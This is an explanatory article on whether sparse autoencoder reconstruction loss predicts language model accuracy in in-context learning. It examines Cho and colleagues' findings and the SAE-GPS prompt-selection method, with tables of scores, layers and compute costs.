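# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction loss as a predictor of language model accuracy under in-context learning

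## What are in-context learning and sparse autoencoder reconstruction loss?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a large language model to do a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, shallow network that researchers train to reconstruct a language model's internal activations from a small number of active features, mostly to find out what those activations represent. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the reconstruction loss measures its error. *On the Versatility of Sparse Autoencoders for In-Context Learning* (Cho, Kwon and Hockenmaier, November 2025) reported that prompts with a higher reconstruction loss tended to give better answers, the reverse of what the word "loss" suggests. If the link holds, it could be useful because researchers can compute the loss without knowing the correct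 answers.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A prompt for judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews might run as follows:

> Review: The soup arrived cold. Target: soup. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: Our waiter could not have been kinder. Target: waiter. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: Lovely wine list, but we queued for an hour. Target: wine list. Sentiment:

The model continues the text, and the correct continuation is "positive". The two solved reviews are exemplars, and the unsolved one is the test item. From here on, "prompt" means the set of exemplars before a test item, so different prompts can share all their test items.

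Accuracy depends on the choice and order of exemplars. In *Toward Efficient Sparse Autoencoder-Guided Steering for Improved In-Context Learning*, Cho and Hockenmaier (2025) drew exemplars at random five times for each of four classification tasks and shuffled each draw three times, which gave 15 prompts per task. They then sorted the prompts into the best, middle and worst five by test score, which was the average of accuracy and F1 (a measure that balances false alarms against misses). With Gemma 2 9B IT, the instruction-tuned version of a nine-billion-parameter Google model, the best five prompts averaged 81.5 on restaurant reviews and the worst five 78.0. On news topics, the averages were 86.8 and 81.9. With Meta's Llama 3 8B, also instruction-tuned, they were 68.9 and 62.0 on an emotion task. Sorting prompts by the same scores being compared somewhat exaggerates these gaps, since part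 of the spread is luck. Still, the results suggest that any method of choosing among such prompts can raise or lower the score by roughly a few points.

The label words, "negative" and "positive" in the example, seem to be part of the reason. Cho and Hockenmaier build on an earlier finding that language models gather information about the possible answers at these words in their early layers and use it later to make the prediction. An exemplar whose text fits its label badly would then be a poor reference point. Their own experiment is consistent with this. Adding a vector to the activations of Gemma 2 9B IT at every token raised its average score over the four tasks from 76.5 to 78.0, while adding it only at the label words raised the score to 80.0. The order of the exemplars matters because each token's activation can depend only on the tokens before it, so moving an exemplar changes the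 information available to later tokens.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each one, a long list of numbers called the activation. The vector passes through the model's layers in turn. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and 3,584 numbers per vector, while Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the vector, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

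*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones. Even a small error there can damage the model's predictions, while a fairly large error in the output of one attention block or MLP does little harm.

Cho and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the input, which in the example is the colon after the final "Sentiment". This is a common choice. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) also make it in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, reasoning that the vector at that position summarises the preceding text and directly conditions the next token.

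### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The individual numbers in an activation vector are hard to interpret because one number often responds to unrelated subjects. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis about the cause, which is called superposition. Under this hypothesis, the model represents more features than the vector has dimensions, so it gives each feature a direction, and the directions overlap. An SAE is meant to separate these features.

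It begins with an encoder, which multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and so produces one score per feature. There are far more features than dimensions, for instance 131,072 features for the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B. An activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of the scores to zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Early SAEs used the ReLU function, which only removes negative scores. TopK keeps the K highest scores and drops the rest. JumpReLU has a learned threshold for each feature. It leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. TopK therefore uses the same number of features for every token, while the number can vary under JumpReLU.

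The short list of surviving scores is the sparse code. A decoder turns it back into a vector of the original size by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its score:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

For training, Lieberum and colleagues minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the number of active features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

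Here $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ counts the non-zero scores and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Older SAEs penalise the sum of the scores instead, and a TopK SAE doesn't need a penalty because K already fixes the count.

Without some such limit, good reconstruction would be easy and not very informative. Even a sparse SAE can reconstruct well without being informative. *SAEBench* (2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per activation could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and give no insight into the model. A sparse description involves some loss, and whoever trains the SAE chooses how much to accept. The same activation will have a higher loss under a sparser SAE, so a loss figure means little unless we know which SAE produced it.

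### Three measures of what the reconstruction misses

The reconstruction loss of one activation is the squared distance between it and its reconstruction:

$$\text{reconstruction loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

The normalised reconstruction error divides this by the squared length of the activation:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x \rVert_2^2}$$

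Suppose a toy TopK SAE with K = 2 and no biases has four features, whose directions are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$, $(0,0,1)$ and $(-1,0,0)$, and receives the activation $x = (6, 2, 3)$. If the encoder measures how far $x$ points along each direction, the scores are 6, 2, 3 and −6. TopK keeps the two largest, 6 and 3. The decoder returns $\hat{x} = (6, 0, 3)$, which misses the middle coordinate, so the reconstruction loss is $2^2 = 4$. The squared length of $x$ is $36 + 4 + 9 = 49$, so the normalised error is $4/49$, or about 0.08. Doubling $x$ would quadruple the loss but not change the normalised error.

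The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) describes a whole dataset. It compares the SAE's total loss with the total loss of a trivial rival that always returns the dataset's average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. For example, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports an "explained variance" that is actually one minus the normalised error. The normalised error divides by the activations' squared lengths, which over a dataset add up to the variance term in the FVU plus a contribution from the average activation. Whenever that average is not zero, the same reconstruction mistakes therefore give a smaller normalised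 error than FVU.

Cho and colleagues use the unnormalized loss, which depends on the length of the raw activations. Lieberum and colleagues note that this length can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites in the model. The loss can therefore be used to compare two prompts at the same layer with the same SAE, but not to compare layers. For example, a loss of 500 at layer 14 and 900 at layer 32 would not show that reconstruction is worse at layer 32.

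### Loss recovered

There is another "loss" in this literature, and it is easy to confuse with reconstruction loss. To test whether an SAE keeps what the model needs, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the activation, let the model run on, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. The plain increase in cross-entropy goes by the name of delta LM loss. Loss recovered puts it on a scale between the untouched model and a model whose activation someone has wiped out:

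$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{untouched}}}$$

*SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) gives an example from Mistral's 7B instruction-tuned model. The model's cross-entropy was 1.70 without intervention, 10.37 with the activation set to zero, and 1.80 with the activation replaced by an SAE's reconstruction. The SAE thus recovered $8.57/8.67$, or about 99%, of the loss added by zeroing. Kissane and colleagues concede that zero is a very unrealistic baseline for the residual stream.

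An SAE can miss a good deal of an activation and still recover nearly all of the loss. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE for each of four base models with about a billion parameters. On average, these SAEs explained 83.1% of the variance and recovered 96.3% of the loss, with the average activation as the baseline instead of zero. The two measures also rank the SAEs differently. The SAE for OLMo-2 explained less of the variance than the one for Gemma 3 (81.2% against 86.8%) but recovered slightly more of the loss (97.1% against 97.0%). So a high reconstruction loss does not by itself mean that the SAE has lost information the model would have used.

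### The public SAEs

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most studies use SAEs that have already been trained. Gemma Scope, a suite that Lieberum and colleagues released at Google DeepMind, took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Its SAEs use JumpReLU and cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. Their training text is mostly English and resembles the data used to train the first Gemma models. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing in the SAEs hurt predictions more on Europarl, a multilingual collection, than on any other text collection they tried. They also found that reconstruction loss in the residual stream starts near zero, climbs steeply over the first few tokens of a text and then levels off gradually, so average loss can depend on prompt length.

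For Llama the situation is less clear. Cho and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B Instruct with "the SAE from layer 25" and do not name it, and at least three releases could fit:

- Han (2024), in *llama-3-8b-it-res*, offers a single SAE for layer 25, trained on the instruction-tuned model itself.
- EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024), from an open-source research group, belongs to the base model. Its one finished SAE has the file name "layers.24", but a note in the release history calls it the 25th layer.
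- Llama Scope, the suite of He and colleagues, covers every layer of a slightly later base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Cho and Hockenmaier name it as the source of their Llama SAEs in their own paper of the same month.

| Release | Language model | Layers | Features per SAE | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues, main suite | Gemma 2 9B, base | all 42 | 16,384 or 131,072 (more widths at some layers) | like Gemma 1's training data; 4 or 8 billion tokens at these widths |
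| Lieberum and colleagues, extra set | Gemma 2 9B IT | 9, 20 and 31, counting from 0 | 16,384 or 131,072 | the same documents in chat format; 4 or 8 billion tokens |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base | all 32 | about 32,000 or 128,000 | SlimPajama |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B, base | one finished | 131,072 | RedPajama v2; about 8.5 billion tokens |
| Han | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25 | 65,536 | OpenWebText; 500 million tokens |

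Cho and colleagues used the 2024 Gemma Scope suite. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### From base models to instruction-tuned ones

Most of these SAEs were trained on base models, which have only learned to continue text. ICL studies often use instruction-tuned versions, which are further trained to follow requests. Cho and colleagues applied the 131,072-feature Gemma Scope SAEs to Gemma 2 9B IT at layers 14, 21, 28, 32, 35 and 42. Only base-model SAEs exist for layers 14, 28, 35 and 42. Gemma Scope numbers layers from 0, but a layer 42 implies counting from 1, so layers 21 and 32 are probably Gemma Scope's 20 and 31. Both kinds of SAE exist for those two layers, and Cho and colleagues do not say which they used. The practice continued in August 2026, when Upadhyaya and Sikdar used Gemma Scope on all 42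 layers of the same instruction-tuned model, though they trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen.

Researchers reuse base-model SAEs on instruction-tuned models partly to avoid training new ones, and partly because there is evidence that instruction tuning often changes the residual stream little. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues compared a base-model SAE with one trained on the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B. On ordinary text, both recovered about 99% of the instruction-tuned model's loss. But the base-model SAE explained 60.9% of the variance in that model's activations, compared with 69.2% for the other SAE, and its squared error was about a quarter larger. These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of activations with extreme norms, mostly at start-of-text and newline tokens, which SAEs trained on the other version of the model reconstructed very badly. Both SAEs reconstructed activations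 worse on instruction data than on ordinary text.

Gemma 2 shows a similar split. Lieberum and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B IT generate 1,024 responses and found that base-model SAEs harmed its predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model, although the base-model SAEs compared less favourably on FVU. They guess that tuning mostly re-weights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones, which a base-model SAE misses but which matter little for predicting the next token. For Llama 3.1, He and colleagues report that splicing in a layer-15 SAE raised cross-entropy by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruction-tuned model. However, they tested the instruction-tuned model on chat histories, and they attribute the smaller increase to a more forgiving task. The SAEs transferred badly at the last layer.

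Reusing a base model's autoencoder on its finetuned version can also fail. Kissane and colleagues could not get it to work on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during finetuning. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, concluded that success depends on the model and on the finetuning.

This result is slightly awkward for a study of reconstruction loss. The reassuring figures mostly measure loss recovered, while reconstruction loss, which Cho and colleagues compute, worsens more when a base-model SAE is applied to an instruction-tuned model. The SAE can still rank prompts consistently, since every prompt goes through the same SAE, but some of what it fails to reconstruct will be whatever instruction tuning added. The question is whether reconstruction loss rises or falls with accuracy across prompts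 that share the same test items.

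## What did the original study measure and find?

Cho and colleagues put 20 different prompts before the same set of restaurant reviews, and the prompts with higher average reconstruction loss also led to higher accuracy. Loss was also higher in the languages that the model handles well. But when they compared individual reviews, the ones that the model always got right had lower loss.

### The hypothesis

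Cho and colleagues expected high reconstruction loss to go with correct answers. They propose that "the richer the knowledge contained in an embedding" (their term for an activation), the harder it is for an SAE to separate it into distinct features, and so the higher the loss. On this view, a good prompt leads the model to use more of its knowledge about the test item. The activation at the last token then contains more of that knowledge, which makes the SAE's reconstruction worse and a correct answer more likely.

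Cho and colleagues hypothesized that knowledge raises both loss and accuracy. They measured loss and accuracy but had no separate measure of knowledge. If they are right, loss and accuracy should be positively correlated, but anything else that raises both would also produce that correlation.

### Tasks, prompts and measurements

Two of the datasets, one of restaurant reviews and one of laptop reviews, come from SemEval 2014, a shared task in language processing. The model does the same thing as in the example about soup and waiters, but with "neutral" as a third possible answer. The restaurant test set has 1,120 items, of which 728 are positive, so a model that always answered "positive" would be right 65% of the time. The laptop test set has 638 items, of which 341 are positive.

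The third dataset is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Cho and colleagues used the 19 subjects in science, technology and mathematics, which together have 3,153 test questions. Elementary mathematics is the largest, with 378.

Each prompt was a random set of exemplars, two per label, so prompts for the sentiment tasks had six. The meaning of "two per label" is less clear for MMLU. If the labels are the four answer letters, a prompt would have eight exemplars, but the paper's table of datasets lists the 19 subjects as the labels.

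By default, Cho and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B IT with the SAE for layer 32, about three quarters of the way through the model. Gemma Scope offers several 131,072-feature SAEs per layer, which differ in sparsity, and they used the one labeled "canonical". Cho and Hockenmaier note that the canonical SAEs typically activate a few hundred features at a time.

Each pair of a prompt $p$ and a test item $i$ gives two numbers: the reconstruction loss at the last token, $\ell(p,i)$, and the result $y(p,i)$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 20 prompts and 1,120 restaurant reviews there are 22,400 such pairs. Averaging over the $N$ test items gives each prompt an average loss and an accuracy:

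$$L(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ell(p,i), \qquad A(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} y(p,i)$$

Cho and colleagues present four plots, which compare different things:

| Comparison | Data | Kind of correlation | Higher loss goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy reviews against all others | Restaurant reviews | Between-item | Worse performance |
| Right against wrong answers, easy reviews excluded | Restaurant reviews | Within-item, as the text describes it | Better performance |
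| Averages of the 20 prompts | Restaurant reviews | Between-prompt | Better performance |
| Averages of the languages | Multilingual MMLU | Between languages | Better performance |

### Easy reviews have lower loss

Cho and colleagues call a review trivial if the model answers it correctly with all 20 prompts. Trivial reviews had a lower loss than the rest, so in this comparison between items, higher loss goes with worse performance. They conclude that the loss can help separate easy items from challenging ones.

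A review counts as trivial only if the model gets it right with all 20 prompts, so a review it gets wrong once is non-trivial, as is one it gets wrong every time. Using more prompts would shrink the trivial group, since each new prompt is another chance for the model to get a review wrong.

Cho and colleagues count this result as support for the hypothesis, but it isn't obvious that it fits. If rich activations have a high loss and lead to right answers, one might expect the reviews with a perfect record to have the highest loss. Perhaps an easy review needs little knowledge, so its activation can be simple and still lead to the right answer. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a low loss could then mean either that the model needed little knowledge or that the prompt failed to bring out the knowledge it needed.

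### On the harder reviews, higher loss goes with right answers

Cho and colleagues then excluded the trivial reviews. For the remaining reviews, they report that prompts with a higher loss were now the ones more likely to produce the correct answer. They describe this as a within-item correlation, in which the review stays fixed and the prompt changes.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose there are only two prompts and two reviews, with these invented losses:

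| | Easy review | Hard review | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 300, right | 400, wrong | 350 | 50% |
| Prompt B | 320, right | 460, right | 390 | 100% |

The hard review has a higher average loss (430 against 310) and lower accuracy, so the correlation between items is negative. Within the hard review, the correlation is positive, because the model is right at a loss of 460 and wrong at 400. The correlation between prompts is also positive, because prompt B has a higher average loss and higher accuracy than prompt A.

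The example also shows why it is hard to tell from an answer's loss alone whether to trust the answer. A loss of 400 is higher than any loss on the easy review, which the model always gets right, but lower than the loss at which it gets the hard review right.

The comparison on harder reviews may not have been strictly within items. Cho and colleagues do not say whether they compared each review only with itself or pooled all the remaining answers. A strict within-item analysis does not need to exclude trivial reviews, because a review with 20 right answers has no wrong ones to compare them with. In a pooled analysis, the exclusion matters a great deal because it removes many right answers with low loss, which would otherwise pull the correlation down. A pooled analysis would also keep any reviews that the model always gets wrong, and their loss would affect the result even though they provide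 no information about the choice of prompt.

### Prompts with higher average loss score better

The main comparison for this subject is between prompts. Cho and colleagues compared the average loss over the restaurant reviews with overall test performance for each of the 20 prompts. They describe the correlation as "very strong", with higher loss associated with better performance.

This plot has 20 points, regardless of how many reviews each point is based on. It is also not independent of the comparison on harder reviews, because both use restaurant reviews and apparently the same 20 prompts. Each trivial review adds the same amount to every prompt's accuracy, so any difference in accuracy between prompts comes from the non-trivial reviews.

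Those differences are probably small. In Cho and Hockenmaier's experiment, accuracy for this model and dataset was 3.5 percentage points higher with the best five prompts than with the worst five. If the 20 prompts here varied by a similar amount, the model would get about 40 more of the 1,120 test reviews right with a good prompt than with a poor one.

The average loss, by contrast, includes the trivial reviews. Cho and colleagues do not discuss whether the better prompts raise the loss on those reviews too. If so, part of the difference in loss is unrelated to whether the model needed help on a particular review, and might reflect something general about the prompt, such as its length.

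They write that the loss correlates strongly with performance "across various tasks", but all three plotted comparisons of prompts or items use restaurant reviews. They show no matching plot for laptop reviews or for MMLU in English.

### Loss is higher in the languages the model handles better

The fourth plot uses a multilingual version of MMLU. *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* (Makaryan, 2024) reports that OpenAI had professional translators put the MMLU test set into 14 languages. The *MMMLU* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists them as Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Swahili and Yoruba. Since the questions are the same in every language, differences in accuracy should mostly reflect how well the model handles each language.

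Cho and colleagues found a "remarkably strong" correlation between a language's loss and the model's performance in it, again with higher loss going with better performance. They suggest that the model understands the task better in strong languages such as English and Chinese, represents it more richly and so produces a higher loss. OpenAI's 14 translations don't include English, so the comparison presumably covers at most 15 languages.

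Comparing languages provides different evidence from comparing prompts, because changing the language changes every word of the test item, the number of tokens and the alphabet, while changing the prompt leaves the test item the same. The loss could track accuracy across languages without helping to choose exemplars, or vice versa.

Cho and colleagues found a lower reconstruction loss in languages that are rare in the SAEs' training text. This is also surprising because Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the Gemma Scope SAEs did worst on Europarl because they were trained mostly on English text, so one would expect a higher loss in those languages. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since the Europarl result concerns next-token predictions, not reconstruction loss.

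The size of the activations might explain part of the pattern. In *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) found that activations in the smaller Gemma 2 2B were up to 26% lower in early layers for medium- and low-resource languages, and about 20% lower in deeper layers. If the 9B model's activation vectors for such a language were also 20% shorter, and the SAE missed the same share of each vector, the reconstruction loss would be 36% lower ($0.8^2 = 0.64$) with no change in the normalised error. The plot shows only the unnormalised loss, so it cannot rule this out.

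Other SAE measures don't necessarily rank languages by how well a model handles them. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes a model built for more than 70 languages and counts the SAE features active per token in 61 of them, using the same sentences in each. Irish had by far the most, about 64, although it is surely not the language with the most training text. South Asian languages written in Indic scripts had the fewest. Even without Irish and one other Celtic outlier, the language with the most active features had about 2.4 times as many as the language with the fewest. This is a different model and a different measure, so the result doesn't refute the finding about loss, but it is a reason to be careful about treating an SAE measure as evidence that a model represents a language more richly.

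Cho and colleagues also leave unclear which language the exemplars were in. OpenAI translated the test set, but exemplars should come from other questions. Cho and colleagues used the MMLU development and validation sets as validation data for this task but don't say whether they translated them. If the exemplars stayed in English, a Swahili question followed several English ones, and the plot would partly reflect how the model and the SAE handle a switch of language.

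Cho and colleagues suggest that developers could use the loss to find the languages in which a model performs poorly and add training data for them. A low loss would then indicate poor performance. For restaurant reviews, however, a low loss indicates the ones that the model tends to get right. Developers would have to know in advance which pattern applies before using the loss to find where a model performs poorly.

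Cho and Hockenmaier presented a separate paper, *Analyzing Multilingualism in Large Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, at the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling. In their steering paper, they cite it as an example of work on the properties of SAE features and mention parallel texts in several languages as a direction for future research, because SAEs pick up small differences between prompts.

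### Missing coefficients and inconsistencies

In their text and captions, Cho and colleagues describe the strength of the relationship between reconstruction loss and accuracy only as "very strong" and "remarkably strong", and give no correlation coefficient, confidence interval or significance test. The paper links to a code repository named SAE-GPS.

Cho and colleagues also define the loss in two ways. In the introduction it is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction (the norm of their difference), and in the equations it is the square of that distance. The choice doesn't change how prompts rank on a single test item, because a larger distance always has a larger square, but it can change how they rank on average. Suppose that on two test items prompt A has distances of 10 and 10, and prompt B has distances of 4 and 15. A has the higher average distance (10 against 9.5),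 but B has the higher average squared distance (120.5 against 100). The between-prompt and between-language plots use averages, so their exact shape depends on the definition. Cho and colleagues probably used the squared version, since it appears in both the formal definition and the description of their method.

Two other statements conflict with the results. Cho and colleagues write in an appendix that all experiments use layer 32, but they report prompt selection at six layers from 14 to 42. In the limitations section, they write that the available SAEs restricted them to Gemma 2, but they also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct. They may have written that section before running the Llama experiments. For Llama, they report results on prompt selection but don't describe any correlation between loss and accuracy.

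### Replication

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. The most similar work is Cho and Hockenmaier's steering paper from the same month, which uses both sentiment datasets, both models, and the activation at the last token. But it examines which SAE features become more or less active when the prompt changes, and does not relate reconstruction loss to accuracy.

A replication should not be expensive, because the models, the Gemma SAEs and the datasets are public, and Cho and colleagues ran everything on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor. For now, the only evidence on laptop reviews, English MMLU and Llama 3 is indirect and comes from their experiments with SAE-GPS, which picks the candidate prompt with the highest loss for each test item.

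## Does choosing prompts by reconstruction loss raise accuracy?

Choosing prompts by reconstruction loss raised accuracy in Cho and colleagues' experiments. SAE-GPS (SAE-Guided Prompt Search) scored 1.3 to 3.0 points above the average candidate prompt on all three tasks with both models, so high loss again went with better performance. However, the gain depends on the layer, and the method needs about ten times as much computing as a single prompt.

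### How SAE-GPS picks a prompt

The candidates in the main experiments are k = 15 random sets of exemplars. For each test item, SAE-GPS works as follows:

1. Put each candidate prompt before the test item and run the model on each combination up to layer l.
2. Pass the activation at the last token through the SAE for that layer and compute the reconstruction loss.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest loss and drop the others.
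4. Run the remaining candidate through the rest of the layers and read off the model's answer.

If $\ell(p,i)$ is the loss for prompt $p$ and test item $i$, the chosen prompt is

$$\hat{p}(i) = \arg\max_{p}\ \ell(p,i)$$

SAE-GPS can choose a different prompt for each test item. Suppose prompts A and B have losses of 410 and 455 on one review, and 390 and 370 on another. SAE-GPS uses the prompt with the higher loss, which is B for the first review and A for the second. It therefore relies on the within-item correlation, and a prompt's high average loss matters only indirectly. It can't change the result on a review that the model gets right with all 15 candidates, or wrong with all 15.

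The method needs labelled exemplars, although Cho and colleagues call it unsupervised because it doesn't use the correct answer to the test item. For the sentiment tasks, 15 sets of six contain up to 90 labelled reviews. These could all go into one long prompt instead, which would take roughly as many tokens as the 15 short ones. Cho and colleagues don't report how the two approaches compare, so we don't know whether SAE-GPS is the best use of the same exemplars.

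### How much computing it takes

If every layer costs the same, running $k$ candidates to layer $l$ of $L$ and finishing only one of them costs

$$\frac{k\,l + (L - l)}{L}\ \text{full passes}$$

With 15 candidates and layer 28 of Gemma's 42, SAE-GPS uses $(15 \times 28 + 14)/42$, or about 10.3 full passes. Majority voting, which runs all 15 candidates to the end and takes the most common answer, uses 15, and a single prompt uses 1. SAE-GPS therefore uses about 31% less compute than majority voting, but about 10 times as much as a single prompt without any search.

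The count leaves out several things, including the SAE, whose encoder and decoder have about 940 million weights at this width, roughly a tenth as many as the language model. These weights take up memory but add little computation, because the SAE processes only one token per candidate.

The count also includes processing the full prompt from scratch on every pass. With random candidates, the same 15 exemplar sets come before every test item, so an implementation could process the exemplars once and store the results, and all three options would then need much less compute per test item. Finally, the count leaves out the compute used to generate the answer. That hardly matters for a label such as "positive", but with long answers majority voting would have to generate 15 of them and SAE-GPS only one. Cho and colleagues did not test tasks with long answers.

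### Scores by task and model

The table gives the scores for both models. The sentiment scores are the average of accuracy and F1, and "MMLU" means the science, technology and mathematics subjects. The "average prompt" column gives the expected score for a candidate chosen at random.

| Model and task | Average prompt | Majority vote | Highest loss (SAE-GPS) | Lowest loss (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
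| Gemma 2 9B IT, restaurant reviews | 80.73 | 80.59 | 83.77 | 78.28 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT, laptop reviews | 75.44 | 76.20 | 77.98 | 72.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B IT, MMLU | 63.94 | 64.28 | 65.20 | 64.11 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, restaurant reviews | 76.84 | 77.23 | 79.10 | 75.62 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, laptop reviews | 75.59 | 75.50 | 77.21 | 74.87 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, MMLU | 45.83 | 45.98 | 47.15 | 44.36 |

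SAE-GPS has the highest score in every row. Its lead over the average prompt is largest for Gemma on restaurant reviews (3.04 points) and smallest for Gemma on MMLU (1.26 points).

Cho and colleagues report standard errors only for the Gemma sentiment results, using five random seeds. On restaurant reviews, the standard error is 0.37 for SAE-GPS and 0.65 for the average prompt. If the two are independent, the gain of 3.04 points is about four times its standard error, and the gain on laptop reviews is nearly five times its standard error. These standard errors reflect variation in which exemplars are drawn but not in which reviews are in the test set, since all five seeds presumably share the same reviews.

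There are no standard errors for MMLU or for Llama. If the MMLU score is plain accuracy, Gemma's gain amounts to about 40 of the 3,153 questions and Llama's to about 42. As a rough guide, if the chosen prompt and an ordinary one led to different results on a tenth of the questions, one right and the other wrong, the standard error from the sample of questions would be about 0.6 points. Each gain would then be a little over two standard errors, so the MMLU gains are probably real.

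Majority voting is a weak baseline, beating the average prompt by at most 0.76 points and falling slightly below it in two of the six rows. Apparently the candidate prompts often lead to the same wrong answers, and a vote can't correct an error that most of them share.

SAE-GPS and the vote differ only when the prompt chosen by SAE-GPS leads to an answer other than the most common one. Its lead of 3.18 points over the vote on restaurant reviews must therefore come from reviews where it chose a less common answer and was right more often than the vote.

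Changing prompts between test items also seems to matter. In the steering experiments by Cho and Hockenmaier, which used the same model and datasets, the best five of 15 fixed prompts scored 1.85 points above the average of all 15 on restaurant reviews and 1.21 points above it on laptop reviews. SAE-GPS scored 3.04 and 2.54 points above its own average without using any test scores. The comparison is loose because some of the 15 prompts differed only in the order of their exemplars and so probably varied less. Still, SAE-GPS seems unlikely to have gained this much just by using one good prompt throughout.

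### Choosing the lowest loss instead

As a control, called "Flipped SAE-GPS", Cho and colleagues chose the candidate with the lowest loss instead of the highest. They kept everything else the same, including the candidates and the switching between them. If the loss contained no information about which prompt works, both choices should score close to the average prompt.

Choosing prompts by reconstruction loss usually doesn't raise accuracy. For Gemma, the prompt with the lowest loss scores 2.45 points below the average prompt on restaurant reviews and 2.94 points below it on laptop reviews. For Llama, the gap is 1.22 points on restaurant reviews, 0.72 on laptop reviews and 1.47 on MMLU. In these five cases, low loss goes with worse performance, as the hypothesis predicts.

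Gemma on MMLU is the exception. The lowest-loss choice scores 64.11, slightly above the average prompt's 63.94, though the difference is about five questions and may well be noise. The evidence for Gemma on MMLU therefore comes only from the highest-loss prompts, which do better than average.

The control shows that the ranking contains information, but not that the SAE is needed to produce it. *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a ranking can work without carefully chosen SAE features. It ranks exemplars by similarity to the test item, computed over SAE features found to be useful. With Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy over four tasks was 73.5% for the top-ranked exemplars and 48.5% for the bottom-ranked ones. With randomly chosen SAE features, the top-ranked exemplars still gave 72.1%, so almost all of the difference came from similarity in general.

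Cho and colleagues do not report whether choosing the candidate with the longest activation vector, or simply the longest prompt, would raise the score as much as SAE-GPS does. Prompt length is a plausible alternative explanation because Lieberum and colleagues found that loss rises over the course of a text.

### The layer matters a lot

Cho and colleagues tried SAE-GPS at six layers of Gemma on the two sentiment tasks. The scores below include standard errors over five seeds, and the cost column uses the formula above.

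| Layer | Full passes | Restaurants, highest loss | Restaurants, lowest loss | Laptops, highest loss | Laptops, lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 5.7 | 81.45 ± 0.11 | 79.76 ± 0.31 | 75.57 ± 0.65 | 74.20 ± 1.39 |
| 21 | 8.0 | 80.67 ± 1.08 | 81.22 ± 1.18 | 76.11 ± 0.41 | 74.11 ± 1.31 |
| 28 | 10.3 | 83.77 ± 0.37 | 78.28 ± 0.30 | 77.98 ± 0.38 | 72.50 ± 1.52 |
| 32 | 11.7 | 83.55 ± 0.33 | 78.42 ± 0.93 | 78.42 ± 0.45 | 72.05 ± 1.42 |
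| 35 | 12.7 | 82.68 ± 0.44 | 78.59 ± 1.00 | 77.96 ± 0.46 | 72.80 ± 2.19 |
| 42 | 15.0 | 82.41 ± 0.52 | 78.95 ± 0.80 | 76.95 ± 0.87 | 73.27 ± 1.47 |
| Average prompt | 1.0 | 80.73 ± 0.65 | | 75.44 ± 0.35 | |
| Majority vote | 15.0 | 80.59 ± 0.91 | | 76.20 ± 0.43 | |

SAE-GPS works best at layers 28 and 32. At layers 35 and 42 it still beats both the average prompt and majority voting, but by a smaller margin on restaurant reviews. By layer 42 it no longer saves computation.

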